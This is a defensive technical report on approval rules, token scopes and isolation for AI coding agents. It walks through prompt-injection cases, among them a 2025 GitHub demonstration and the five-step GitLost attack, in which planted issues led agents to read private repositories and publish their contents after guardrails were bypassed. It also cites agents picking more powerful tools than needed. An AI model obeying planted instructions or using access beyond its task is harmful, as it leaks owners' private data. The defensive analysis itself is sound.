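| Codex | Commands that begin with the same words | Commands run in the sandbox, and Codex asks before going beyond it | Full access, also called "yolo" |
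| Cursor | Calls on the allowlist | Shell commands run in the sandbox where possible, and an automatic reviewer checks the rest | Run Everything |
| VS Code with Copilot | An exact command or a wider group of commands | VS Code asks where its settings require confirmation | Global auto-approval, or "/yolo" for one session |

These systems change often. The details here applied to Claude Code in November 2026, to Codex between May and July, and to Cursor in July and August.

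### The set of actions that need no approval

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Approval to Abuse*, define the actions that run without approval as a union of sets:

*A*(*P*) = *S* ∪ ⟦π₁⟧ ∪ ⟦π₂⟧ ∪ … ∪ ⟦πₙ⟧

Here *S* contains the actions that the sandbox permits without approval, *P* is the collection of stored allow rules π₁ to πₙ, and ⟦π⟧ contains every action that the rule π matches. The overlap between the resulting set *A* and the agent's credentials determines the blast radius. Saving a rule adds all of ⟦π⟧ to *A* at once, including actions unrelated to the current task. Deny rules block matching calls and ask rules force a prompt, so if *D* contains the actions they match, the remaining set is roughly *A*(*P*) without *D*.

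For example, an agent might be able to read and edit files in a project folder without asking. Its token gives it access to the public repository "website" and the private repository "billing". The developer approves three calls and saves an always-allow rule each time.

| Stored rule | Call the developer approved | What now runs without approval |
|---|---|---|
| The exact command "npm test" | Running the project's tests | That command, without added arguments |
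| "python *" | Running one Python script | Any Python program, and through it almost any program |
| The GitHub server's tool for reading files | Reading a file in "website" | Reading files in "website", "billing" and every other repository the token reaches |

The first rule adds a single command to the set, but it fixes only the command's text. The project's files determine what the tests do, and the agent can edit those files without asking, so even this rule lets it run code that the developer hasn't seen. If the tests run in a sandbox, the sandbox still limits what that code can reach. In Codex, however, the allow rule would make the tests run outside the sandbox.

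The second rule is much broader than it looks, because a Python program can do almost anything the developer's account permits, including reading files, connecting to the internet and starting other programs. Rules for tools that launch other commands have the same problem. Anthropic gives the example of "devbox run *", which matches any command after "run", and advises developers to write a separate rule for each inner command instead.

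The third rule contains only the names of an MCP server and one of its tools, so it matches every call to that tool, whatever the arguments. The repository is one of those arguments, and Claude Code's allow rules can't restrict it, because Claude Code skips any MCP rule with a condition in parentheses when it loads a settings file. A developer who clicked "don't ask again" while the agent was reading a public file has therefore also approved reading private ones. If the token reaches 30 repositories, the rule covers all 30. In the GitHub demonstration of May 2025, a stored approval of this kind would have let the agent read the private repositories without a prompt.

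A developer can widen an MCP rule to allow every tool on a server, or only a group of them, such as all GitHub tools whose names begin with "get_". This group excludes tools that write data, provided that the server's tool names are consistent. The allowed tools can still read private repositories, and only a narrower access token can prevent that.

Sometimes the agent suggests how broad a rule should be. Codex may propose a prefix when it asks to go beyond the sandbox, and OpenAI tells users to review the suggestion carefully before accepting it. Yang and colleagues found in October 2026 that repository content can influence how broad a rule an agent proposes. A developer who is unsure about a proposed rule can approve the call once and write a narrower rule later.

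### How broad developers' rules are

Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. It said 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters, such as Python or Node.js, that were "essentially equivalent in practice". Anthropic said the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

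All three percentages probably refer to active users, which would mean that about 97% of the people who had written a shell rule had at least one that let the agent run almost anything. If the 5% and 43% instead refer to people who had written a rule, about 24% of active users had one of these broad rules. Even the lower figure would mean that a large minority of active users rarely saw a prompt that could stop a determined attack through the shell. People catch few dangerous commands when prompted, but that matters little for this group because the prompt may never appear.

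Anthropic also reported that 62% of users had either used bypass mode, in which the agent runs actions without asking, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure is harder to interpret because it counts someone who once stored a rule for a test command the same as someone who turns off every prompt each morning.

A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, though a small group of heavy users could account for much of that share. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these sessions ran isolated in a container or virtual machine, where it considers the mode acceptable. A session in a disposable container with no valuable credentials is far less dangerous than one on a laptop with production credentials.

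All these figures describe one product and predate the switch to auto mode as the default. They come from the same post as the experiment with 1,053 testers, so the same caution about Anthropic's interest applies. Users of other agents may store fewer broad rules. Codex, for instance, runs ordinary commands in a sandbox without asking, so its users have less reason to write a rule for Python.

### Why auto mode sets the broadest rules aside

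In auto mode, Claude Code checks stored rules before it runs the automatic reviewer. A call that matches an allow rule normally runs at once, without review. If a developer has an allow rule for "python *", the agent could therefore bypass the reviewer for almost any command by running it through Python.

To prevent this, Claude Code drops certain allow rules when a session enters auto mode. These include rules that allow all shell commands, wildcard rules for interpreters, and rules for commands that run scripts through a package manager or for the tool that starts further agents. Narrow rules such as "npm test" stay in force. The list was extended in 2026 because a broad allow rule for the tool that runs monitoring commands, which also uses the shell, had let those commands skip the reviewer.

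Claude Code keeps the dropped rules in the settings file and applies them again as soon as the developer leaves auto mode. This can surprise someone who switches to manual approval to be more careful. If the settings still contain "python *", Claude Code runs Python programs in manual mode without a prompt or a reviewer. Developers who created such rules before auto mode existed would be safer deleting them.

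OpenAI also leaves it to users to keep their rules narrow. *Auto-review* recommends rules for precise commands, such as "cargo test", rather than for "python" or "curl", because broad rules often let through actions that the reviewer is supposed to check.

### What deny rules and argument-level rules can do

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a developer who denies every Amazon cloud command cannot use an allow rule to make an exception for a harmless one. The same order applies across settings files. If either the project's settings or the developer's personal settings deny a call, the other cannot allow it. The harness enforces these rules regardless of what the model has read.

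A deny rule for an entire tool is the most dependable kind, because Claude Code removes the tool from the model's list and refuses to run it. A developer who never needs the agent to merge pull requests can deny the GitHub server's merge tool, which blocks every call to it, whatever the arguments. The agent might still be able to merge them another way, such as with a shell command that uses the same token.

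Rules for particular shell commands are weaker because they match the text of the command, and most programs can be started in more than one way. Anthropic states that a deny rule covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Similarly, a rule against reading a file applies to Claude Code's own file tools and to familiar shell commands that name the file, but not to a Python script that opens the file itself. Even a long list of deny rules therefore gives little protection against an injected agent that is allowed to run any Python program. Anthropic directs users who need a firm limit to the sandbox, where the operating system applies the restriction to every process the command starts.

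Argument-level rules can block a call or force a prompt when one argument has a certain value, but they cannot approve a call. Anthropic explains that one acceptable value doesn't show that the whole call is safe. For example, a pull request to the right repository may still contain the wrong text. Each rule can test only one argument, and it doesn't match when the model leaves that argument out. For MCP tools, Claude Code accepts argument-level deny rules only as a startup option and ignores them in settings files.

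With such a rule, a developer could stop the agent from reading "billing" while leaving the reading tool available. But the developer would have to list every repository to block, and the list would miss any private repository created later. A token limited to "website" excludes new repositories automatically.

Developers can write more precise checks as hooks, small programs that Claude Code runs before each tool call. A hook can inspect the full call and block it even if an allow rule matches. For example, it could refuse any call that names a repository other than the one in use. But someone has to write and maintain the hook, and a mistake in it can leave a gap. Add-ons, which Anthropic calls mods, can approve a call that a deny rule would refuse if the machine has no centrally managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login.

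### Bypass modes and administrator locks

Claude Code's bypass mode removes almost all prompts, including those for changes to the agent's own settings. Deny rules still apply, and Claude Code still stops commands it recognises as attempts to delete the home folder or the whole disk, unless the user has turned off that check. Anthropic says the mode offers "no protection against prompt injection". A repository's shared settings file cannot turn the mode on.

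An agent can also run without prompts and keep its limits. Codex has a "never ask" policy that works with any sandbox setting, so the agent can work uninterrupted within the limits the sandbox sets. OpenAI defines full access as this policy combined with no sandbox, and its *Agent approvals & security* labels the combination an elevated risk. Unlike bypass mode, Claude Code's "dontAsk" mode refuses every call that would otherwise need a prompt, so only calls that are already approved or never needed approval can run.

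Cursor's Run Everything mode uses neither the sandbox nor the reviewer. In VS Code, a global setting removes confirmation prompts in every project. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* recommends the single-session version to people who don't need the prompts removed everywhere. A developer who turns on the global setting for a toy project will still have it on when opening a sensitive one.

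Companies can limit these choices for their staff. In Claude Code, administrators can disable bypass mode and distribute deny rules that developers cannot override. In Codex, they can enforce restrictive command rules and, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*, list the permission profiles users may select. Codex then rejects any profile not on the list, including those OpenAI adds in later versions. The security company Cantina reports that organisations using VS Code can centrally decide which tools can be approved automatically.

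Disabling bypass mode leaves in place any broad rules that developers have already saved. An employee who cannot use the mode but has allowed all shell commands will still see few prompts for them. A separate setting in Claude Code makes it apply only the administrator's rules, so "always allow" rules that developers saved earlier no longer have any effect. A company that wants to control what agents do without approval needs to disable bypass mode, turn on this setting, and supply enough narrow rules of its own for ordinary work to continue.

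## Access tokens and how narrowly they can be scoped

The service, rather than the developer's machine, enforces an access token's limits, so they still hold if the developer approves the wrong call or saves a rule that is too broad. How much they help depends on the type of token the developer chose and what it permits.

### What GitHub checks when a token arrives

A coding agent's request to GitHub contains an operation, the repository or other resource it concerns, and the token. GitHub identifies the token's owner and refuses the request if the token has expired or someone has revoked it. It then checks both the owner's own access and the token's limits. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a token never gives its owner extra access, and its scopes or permissions can only reduce what it can do. In set notation:

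*C* = *U* ∩ *T*

The blast radius depends on *C*, the set of actions the credentials authorise, and on the set of actions the agent can take without a prompt. An action is in *C* only if it is in both *U*, the set of actions the token's owner may take, and *T*, the set of actions the token's permissions cover. A scope for administering organisations doesn't turn an ordinary member into an administrator, because those actions aren't in *U*. A developer who owns 50 private repositories can keep an agent out of 49 of them by limiting the token's permissions to the other one.

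For tokens that use scopes, GitHub's reply to a request lists the scopes the token has and the scopes the requested action accepts, according to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*. A developer can therefore see part of the permission check.

GitHub has no way to check whether the developer or a planted issue prompted a request, because what the developer typed goes only to the model. Adding a field for the reason behind the request wouldn't solve this, because the agent would fill it in, and an injected agent could give any reason the attacker chose.

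### Four kinds of GitHub token

A classic token gives access to every repository its owner can access, including those of organisations that allow such tokens. Its scopes are broad. The "repo" scope gives full read and write access to code in public and private repositories, and also covers the list of collaborators, webhooks (automatic notifications to other services) and some of an organisation's projects and team memberships. Deleting a repository requires a separate scope.

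GitHub introduced fine-grained tokens in October 2022 (GitHub, 2022). The developer picks one user or organisation, chooses from that owner's repositories, and sets a read or write permission for each type of resource. A token can, for example, be allowed to read issues but not change code. Every fine-grained token can also read all public repositories on GitHub.

Developers create both of these tokens themselves. With an OAuth grant, they instead click a button to let an application act as them, and the application receives the token. OAuth grants use the same broad scopes as classic tokens. GitHub notes that an application has to request the "repo" scope even if it only needs to read a private repository's code. That scope also lets it edit the code and the repository's settings.

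A GitHub App is an application with its own identity that someone installs on chosen repositories. The app uses a private key to obtain installation tokens. According to GitHub, it can limit each token it requests to some of the installation's repositories and permissions. Otherwise, the token covers all the repositories and permissions granted to the installation.

| | Classic token | Fine-grained token | OAuth grant | GitHub App installation token |
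|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | All that the owner can reach | Chosen ones belonging to one owner, plus read access to all public ones | All that the user can reach | Those chosen at installation, or fewer |
| Read and write | Broad scopes; "repo" includes both | Separate permissions for each type of resource | Broad scopes; "repo" includes both | Separate permissions for each type of resource |
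| Lifetime | Optional expiry date | Optional expiry date, unless a policy sets a maximum | Until someone revokes it | One hour |
| Organisation's control | Can block all classic tokens | Can require approval of each token | Can require approval of each application | An owner or repository administrator installs the app |
| How to end access | Delete the token | Delete the token; the organisation can also revoke it | Withdraw the application's authorisation | Uninstall the app or remove repositories from it |

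GitHub also revokes some tokens without waiting for the owner. According to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*, it revokes personal and OAuth tokens that go unused for a year, and any valid token that someone pushes to a public repository. Anyone who finds a leaked personal or OAuth token can report it and have it revoked without logging in.

These measures mostly address stolen or forgotten tokens. They help less against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need a copy of the token if the agent will use it on request. The GitHub demonstration of May 2025 needed only a few calls, which would easily fit into an hour. GitHub's own software kits also request a new installation token when the old one expires, so an agent can keep its access all day. Short lifetimes are worth having, but during an attack it matters more which repositories and permissions the token covers.

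Developers don't always know which kind of access they have granted. GitHub hosts a remote version of its MCP server that they can sign in to instead of pasting a token. Each program that offers this sign-in has to register either an OAuth app or a GitHub App, according to the server's documentation (GitHub, 2026). Two editors with similar sign-in buttons can therefore get different access.

### How much one broad token opens

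In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) compare what a common type of token allows with what a simple task requires. A classic GitHub token with the "repo" scope lets an agent use about 40 of the GitHub MCP server's tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository the user can access. To summarise one repository's open issues, the agent needs two read-only tools in that repository.

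The paper doesn't assume a number of repositories, so suppose the developer can reach 30, all private except the one whose issues need summarising. The number of tool-repository pairs that the token leaves open to the agent through the server is then the number of tools multiplied by 30.

| Access | Tools | Repositories | Pairs of tool and repository | Pairs that can write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
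| Classic token with the "repo" scope | 40 | 30 | up to 1,200 | up to 480 |
| All 30 repositories, read-only | 24 | 30 | up to 720 | 0 |
| One repository, read and write | 40 | 1 | up to 40 | up to 16 |
| What the summary needs | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The counts are upper limits, because a few tools, such as the one that returns the user's own profile, don't act on a repository. The counts also treat reading a file and merging a pull request as equal, so they don't measure danger. They do show that the choice of repositories can matter more than the choice between reading and writing. In this example, removing every write tool eliminates 40% of the pairs, while restricting the token to one repository eliminates 97%.

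The table covers only the server's tools. A coding agent with a shell might also use the same token to call GitHub directly, and the "repo" scope would let it do things that no tool on the server offers.

Agents may also use the extra tools when they don't need them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a benchmark of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. A broad token therefore increases the damage from ordinary mistakes as well as from attacks.

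### Which token would have stopped the 2025 attack

In the demonstration, a planted issue led the agent to read the owner's private repositories and publish what it found in a pull request on the public repository. Invariant Labs didn't say what kind of token the account used, but the token must have allowed both steps. A token that blocked either step would have prevented the theft as it was carried out here.

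| Token | Reads the private repositories | Opens a pull request in the public one | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, "repo" scope | Yes | Yes | The attack can succeed |
| Classic, "public_repo" scope | No | Yes | No private code or files from GitHub to publish |
| Fine-grained, public repository only, read and write | No | Yes | No private code or files from GitHub to publish |
| Fine-grained, all repositories, read-only | Yes | No | Private text reaches the model, but this token cannot publish it |
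| Fine-grained, public repository only, read-only | No | No | Both steps fail |

Parkinson and colleagues say the last token would have prevented the attack. It would also have been enough for the task, because the owner had asked the agent only to look at the open issues of a public repository, which any fine-grained token can read.

A read-only token for all repositories blocks the pull request, but the private text still enters the model's input, and an agent with a web tool or a shell may have another way to send it out. Keeping the private text away from the agent is safer than relying on blocking every way to send it out.

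The "public_repo" scope limits a classic token to public repositories but still allows writing to them. A developer who needs a classic token for open-source work could use this scope to prevent the token from accessing private code. The scope may cause problems with the GitHub MCP server, whose documentation lists the full "repo" scope as required for many tools.

Even with access to only one repository, an injected agent can do harm. If the token allows writing, the agent can post comments under the owner's name, close valid bug reports, or open a pull request that weakens the code. Permission to write a repository's contents can also let it push changes straight to the main branch, unless the repository has rules against that. Permission to edit workflow files, which define a repository's automated jobs, can give the agent more access, because those jobs run with their own tokens. Even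 with a read-only token, a planted issue can distort the agent's summary, and the owner might act on the false information.

#### When a task needs both repositories

Suppose a stranger reports a bug in the public repository "website", and to fix it the agent has to read the report, read code in the private repository "billing", and open a pull request in "website". A token that permits this work also permits everything the 2025 attack did. In both cases, GitHub would receive an authorised read followed by an authorised pull request.

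An agent that holds one token that can only read "billing" and another that can write to "website" can't change the billing code. It can still leak text it reads with the first token by putting it in a pull request it opens with the second. Invariant Labs' proposed limit of one repository per session would block both the leak and the legitimate fix.

The developer can instead divide the work between two sessions. The first could read "billing" without seeing the stranger's text and write a short description of the relevant behaviour. The developer could check that description before giving it to the second session, which has access only to "website". Parkinson and colleagues describe a similar hand-off and warn that starting a new session achieves nothing if it regains the same access. If the work is not divided, a person or a program has to compare the outgoing text with what the agent has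 read, because a token cannot make that comparison.

#### No controlled comparison

The outcomes in the table are inferred from how GitHub enforces permissions, not from a test of each token. Invariant Labs didn't report repeating its attack with narrower tokens. Parkinson and colleagues report no controlled comparison of the damage under different token scopes, and GitHub's documentation and Microsoft's guidance on agent permissions don't include one either.

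A useful experiment would give the same agent the same tasks and planted issues with several different tokens, then count unauthorised reads and writes as well as legitimate tasks the agent failed to finish. It would need to run long enough to show how often developers replaced a narrow token with a broader one after the narrow one got in their way. There is good reason to believe that GitHub refuses requests outside a token's limits, but without such a study there is no estimate of how much damage narrower tokens would prevent in everyday use.

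### Limits inside the GitHub MCP server

The GitHub MCP server has its own settings that restrict the agent. Read-only mode removes every tool that can write, even if the developer has asked for one by name. Developers can also choose groups of tools or, since December 2025, individual ones. GitHub (2025) gives the example of someone who needs only two tools, for reading files and pull requests, and would otherwise have to load 27. It presents the feature mainly as a way to save space in the model's input. Loading only three to ten tools can reduce that input by roughly 60–90%.

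The same release added lockdown mode, which restricts the content the agent can read instead of the tools it can use. In public repositories, the server returns an error when the agent tries to read an issue or pull request whose author cannot push code, and it omits comments and reviews by people without push access. This is essentially the filter that someone proposed after the 2025 demonstration. It would probably have kept the planted issue from the agent, but it also hides outsiders' legitimate bug reports. It doesn't affect text that reaches the agent by other routes, such as a web page or downloaded code.

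Two protections are less disruptive but narrower. By default, the server removes text that readers of the page can't see from issues and pull requests, but visible instructions still get through. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) also announced scanning of tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access tokens, but warned that this wouldn't stop leaks of other data. The personal details that the agent leaked in the demonstration are not the kind of data that a scanner for tokens and passwords is designed to detect.

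None of these settings limits the agent to chosen repositories or changes the token's permissions. When read-only mode hides a tool, the agent can no longer call it through that server, but GitHub would still accept the same operation from any other program that presented the token.

| Set-up | Does the agent see write tools? | Would GitHub accept a write with this token? |
|---|---|---|
| Classic "repo" token, normal mode | Yes | Yes |
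| Classic "repo" token, read-only mode | No | Yes |
| Read-only fine-grained token, normal mode | Yes | No |
| Read-only fine-grained token, read-only mode | No | No |

The list of tools an agent sees can therefore give the wrong impression of what it can do. In January, GitHub (2026) announced that its server would read a classic token's scopes at startup and hide the tools they don't cover. For fine-grained tokens, the server shows every tool, and GitHub's API refuses any calls the token doesn't permit. A developer using a read-only fine-grained token may therefore see tools for merging or deleting, but the API will refuse the agent's calls to them. A classic token may still give the agent a great deal of access even when the list is short.

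The difference matters most for coding agents, which often have shell access. GitHub's instructions for running the server locally suggest keeping the token in an environment variable or a ".env" file. An agent that can read either could use the token without going through the server. An agent that can edit the server's configuration might also be able to turn off read-only mode, but that would not add permissions to the token.

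Read-only mode also depends on the server working correctly. In Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode*, a developer who claimed no special knowledge of security examined the source code and found that the server itself filters out the write tools. The developer concluded that a programming mistake could let one through. A read-only token would still stop the write. Using both settings also keeps the agent from trying calls that GitHub is certain to refuse.

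### Azure DevOps and separate identities for agents

The problem also exists outside GitHub. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, July 2026) reported that hidden instructions in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for storing code and managing software projects, could lead coding agents to sensitive data. The agents reached it with the developer's own permissions. What an agent's credentials allow matters on every platform, while a setting in GitHub's server offers no protection on the others.

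In both cases, the agent borrowed a person's access. It could instead have its own identity, with permissions chosen for it. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends this for every agent. Each identity should have a named human owner and a written purpose, and companies should be able to shut it down quickly. Microsoft advises against sharing one secret among several agents, because nobody can then tell which agent acted or cut off one without disrupting the others.

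A GitHub App provides such an identity. Actions taken with its installation tokens appear under a bot's name, whereas actions under an OAuth grant appear to come from the user. A GitHub App can also act on a user's behalf, and GitHub then shows that the app performed the action for that person. If an odd pull request appears, the team can use the label to decide whether to question a colleague or suspend an agent.

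According to Microsoft, teams often fail to decide whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or a mixture of the two. The logs may then record a tool call but not who authorised it. Microsoft recommends that each log entry include the agent's identity, the role and scope it used, the resource, and the user it acted for.

The benefit of giving an agent its own identity is that its permissions can be chosen separately from the developer's. A separate identity doesn't make the agent less likely to follow a planted instruction, and an agent with access to every repository can still leak all of them. Microsoft suggests small roles for individual tasks, such as drafting a ticket, and separate roles for gathering information and for changing things. Deleting or exporting data, or changing permissions, should require extra approval. When a task needs more access, the agent should receive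 it for a limited time and then return to its basic role.

A coding team could follow this advice with two GitHub Apps. The first could only read issues. The second could open pull requests in a single repository, and would run only after a developer had chosen an issue to fix. The stranger's text could still mislead either agent, but the one that reads all incoming issues couldn't change anything.

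Microsoft also warns against judging each connection separately. A connection to a mailbox, file store, ticket tracker or code host may seem harmless by itself, but an agent with all four can combine their data. This is the two-repository problem on a larger scale, and for the same reason, separate tokens don't solve it.

An identity system can also limit which permissions an agent receives. Entra ID, Microsoft's service for managing accounts and permissions, blocks agent identities from receiving many of the most powerful roles, even with an administrator's consent. This protects against someone carelessly granting those roles, but many ordinary permissions would be enough to leak a private repository.

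Microsoft sells the identity products that companies would use to follow this advice. Its guidance describes typical mistakes but not how common they are, and it includes no measurements of how much the remedies help. Companies can follow the recommendation to separate an agent's permissions from its user's without those products, since GitHub Apps and fine-grained tokens allow much the same thing.

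### Why broad tokens persist

A token scoped for one task may be too narrow for the next. Parkinson and colleagues follow the same developer from summarising issues to fixing a failing build, which requires write access, and then to a task in another repository. The developer has to stop and change a narrow token's permissions each time, whereas a classic token with the "repo" scope works for all three tasks.

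Microsoft describes how agents end up with permissions that nobody planned. A team gives an agent a broad read-only role because its first job involves no changes. Later, the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants more write access than the new job requires instead of reconsidering the role. Other teams make an agent an administrator to get a trial running and never reduce its access afterwards. Temporary access also becomes permanent when it has no expiry date.

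Excess permissions also attract little attention because most go unused. Parkinson and colleagues cite a security vendor's analysis in which accounts and other identities across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. An overly broad token may cause no visible problem until an attack, whereas missing permissions cause an error within minutes.

Broad tokens are also easier to set up. For a classic token, a developer only has to tick "repo". For a fine-grained token, the developer has to select an owner, the repositories, an expiry date, and the right entries from a list of more than 25 repository permissions. If the organisation requires approval, the token can read only public resources until an administrator has reviewed it. A GitHub App takes even more work to set up, because a program has to sign a request with the app's private key and exchange it for a new token every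 hour.

GitHub's instructions don't always encourage developers to limit access. GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens over classic ones, yet the documentation for its MCP server lists "repo" under the heading "Minimum scopes". GitHub also offers links that pre-fill the form for a fine-grained token. The link for updating code and opening pull requests includes permission to edit workflow files, with a note to remove it if it isn't needed. Many developers will presumably accept the form as it is.

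For some work, a fine-grained token isn't available at all. According to GitHub's documentation, such tokens cannot:

- contribute to a public repository where the developer isn't a member;
- contribute to a repository as an outside collaborator;
- cover more than one organisation at once;
- access GitHub's package storage or projects owned by a user account;
- use the interface for reporting the results of automated checks on code.

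GitHub says it is working to close these gaps. The first is a particular security problem because people who contribute to others' open-source projects read a lot of text written by strangers, and GitHub directs them in its documentation to use a classic token. A classic token with the "repo" scope also gives access to all of the developer's private repositories. Developers who work only on public projects can avoid this with the "public_repo" scope, but there is no equivalent for an outside collaborator on a company's private repository.

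GitHub also limits each user to 50 fine-grained tokens, so developers can't always create a separate one for every purpose. A developer with 30 repositories who wanted separate read and write tokens for each would need 60. GitHub recommends an app for anyone who needs more than 50.

Most developers don't need that much separation. They can keep one read-only fine-grained token for working through public issues and another that can write to the one or two repositories they are working on and expires after a month. They would have to edit the second token when they changed projects, which takes a few minutes. If a planted issue misled the agent while it was using the first token, the agent couldn't use that token to read private code or change anything on GitHub.

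## Agents with organisation-wide access and no one to ask

Many teams run coding agents in automated jobs that nobody watches. GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, can start a job when, for example, someone opens an issue or a pull request in a repository. A workflow file in the repository lists the events that start the job and the steps it carries out on a temporary machine called a runner. Those steps might run the project's tests or start an agent that sorts bug reports, reviews proposed code or answers questions.

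On a public repository, an outsider can therefore start the agent as well as write the text it reads. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* points out that opening a pull request can be enough. Teams store the credentials the job needs as secrets, which GitHub passes to it. These usually include a key for the model provider's service, and the agent can often read the secrets from its environment.

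Confirmation prompts don't help here because nobody is available to answer them, so the harness has to either run each call or refuse it. The set *A* of actions that run without approval therefore contains everything the workflow's settings permit, and the blast radius depends on those settings and the job's credentials.

Attackers can also keep trying, and the agent's public replies may show them what failed. If Schneier's 0.2% success rate per attempt for Claude Opus 5 applied to these jobs and each attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 350 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. The true number would probably be higher, because 15 independent attempts would have a 3.0% chance of success and the benchmark found 2.0%. A maintainer would probably notice hundreds of odd issues, but perhaps only after one of them had worked.

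### The workflow token and what widens it

GitHub automatically creates a short-lived credential, called a workflow token, for every run. According to GitHub's *Token Reference*, it works only in the repository where the workflow runs and cannot trigger other workflows. The workflow file sets what the token can read and write there. An agent with only this token can't open the organisation's other private repositories, even if an attacker writes an issue instructing it to.

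Within its own repository, the token used to have much more access than most jobs needed. *Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows* (Koishybayev et al., USENIX Security 2022) examined about 447,000 workflows and classed 99.8% as over-privileged, because the token could write to the repository when it should have started with read access. In February 2023, GitHub made read-only access the default for new organisations and for new repositories in personal accounts. Existing organisations and repositories kept their settings, and new repositories inherit their organisation's setting, so some still start with write access.

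GitHub began previewing Agentic Workflows in February 2026. A team describes a task in a Markdown file, and GitHub's software converts the file into an ordinary workflow that runs Claude, Copilot, Codex or Gemini. By default, the agent can read the workflow's own repository and all public ones, according to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*. Someone has to add a credential before the agent can read other private repositories.

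| Credential for reading | Private repositories it covers | How the workflow gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow token | The workflow's own | Automatically, for one run |
| Personal access token named in the workflow file | Those its owner chose | From a stored secret |
| Personal access token stored under a reserved name | Those its owner chose | Automatically, if the secret exists |
| GitHub App token | The workflow's own, unless the team lists others | Created for one run, then revoked |

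A token stored under the reserved name is easy to overlook because the workflow file doesn't have to mention it. A team might store one so that a single agent can compare code across repositories. If a colleague later adds an agent to the same repository to answer public issues, that agent will have the same access unless its workflow specifies another credential. Someone reviewing only the new workflow file wouldn't see that the agent has this access.

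A team may also add a token for a reason unrelated to private code. For example, workflows need one to use the GitHub-hosted version of the MCP server. If the person creating the token selects "All repositories", the agent gains access to private repositories as a side effect.

Agentic Workflows can also limit which repositories its GitHub tools may open. The default is "all", which allows every repository the token covers. Setting this to "current" would restrict the agent to the workflow's own repository, even if someone had supplied a broader token.

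### GitLost

Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, disclosed an attack on Agentic Workflows on 6 July 2026 and named it GitLost. Levi, in *GitLost*, describes a workflow that ran when someone assigned an issue. Its agent could read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones, and post a comment in reply. The attack had five steps:

1. The researchers opened an issue in a public repository. It looked like a routine request from a colleague.
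2. The assignment of the issue started the workflow.
3. The agent read the issue and followed the instructions in it.
4. The agent read the README file of the public repository and that of a private one.
5. The workflow posted the contents of both files as a comment on the public issue, where anyone could read them.

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma used its own repositories for the test. The private README contained only a title and a short description. But the agent had access to more than that file, and a real private repository could contain valuable code or customer data.

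Levi writes that an attacker only had to open an issue and wait, but the issue also had to be assigned, either automatically or by a member of staff. Levi says an automation assigned it in the test, while MCP Directory's *GitLost* says the researchers assigned it themselves. Levi adds that the attack also worked with other triggers. If a workflow runs whenever someone opens an issue, the attack would need no action from anyone inside the organisation.

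GitHub had guardrails meant to prevent this kind of leak, but Noma got past them after repeated attempts. The published run shows that the leak can happen, but not how often. According to settings that MCP Directory copied from the test, the model was Claude Opus 4.6, while Expert Insights says Copilot processed the issue. If the settings are right, Noma's attack worked on the same model that had resisted every injection attempt in the coding test VentureBeat reported.

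#### Which access was the default

The workflow file listed only read permissions for the code, issues and pull requests in its own repository. With GitHub's defaults, the agent could not have opened the private repository. According to MCP Directory, the researchers had added a separate, broader token that gave it that access. They had also chosen to let the workflow post comments. The workflow ran unattended by GitHub's default, and SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) notes that no human signs off before the agent acts.

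Several developers objected to Noma's description of GitLost as a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. One wrote on the test issue that the researchers had created a token for private repositories and handed it to an AI, and asked, "That's your own choice, no?" Another pointed out that GitHub tells users to grant access to as few repositories as possible. A commenter on Hacker News compared the set-up to an ordinary automated job that holds secrets and runs strangers' pull requests.

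The critics are right that the agent stayed within the access the researchers had given it. MCP Directory replies that a demonstration has to create the conditions it tests, and that what matters is how many organisations have given a broad token to an agent that responds to public issues. It guesses that more have done so than have checked, but gives no count. GitLost is good evidence that this configuration is dangerous, but it doesn't measure how common the configuration is.

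#### GitHub's response and known attacks

Noma told GitHub about the attack before publishing and proposed a note in the documentation warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. In early July, The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had not added the note or answered questions from The Register, a technology news site. Forkast reports that GitHub did update its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration. The two accounts may describe different dates. Forkast and MCP Directory both report that GitHub issued no public statement and no CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. MCP Directory adds that there was no code fix at the time of publication.

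*GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reports that no one had confirmed a real attack using GitLost by 7 September 2026. Such a leak leaves a public comment, so it is easier to discover than a theft through a hidden channel, although someone still has to recognise the text as private.

### Separating reading from writing

GitHub designed Agentic Workflows with prompt injection in mind. The agent runs in a read-only job and can only propose actions, such as posting a comment. A second job, with its own write permission, carries out a proposed action if the workflow allows that type. GitHub calls these actions safe outputs. If a team uses a GitHub App, each job gets its own short-lived token.

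MCP Directory describes several more layers. A separate container holds the credentials for the agent's tools, so the credentials never enter the agent's own container. A firewall limits which network addresses the agent can reach, and a check scans the agent's proposals for suspicious content before the second job acts on them. GitHub sums up the design as isolation, constrained outputs and comprehensive logging.

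Under these limits, the agent in the GitLost test could not delete a branch, merge code or change anything in the private repository. It could only post a comment, but that was enough to leak the file. According to MCP Directory, the settings for the second job restricted the type of action but accepted any text in the comment.

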